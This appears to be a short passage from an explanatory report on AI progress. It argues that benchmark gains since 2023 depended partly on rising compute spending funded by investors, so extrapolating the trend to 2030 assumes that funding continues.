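Models' test scores have improved since 2023 partly because companies spent far more on computing power, and they could raise that money partly because earlier models had done so well. Extending the trend to 2030 therefore assumes that investors will keep funding these improvements.
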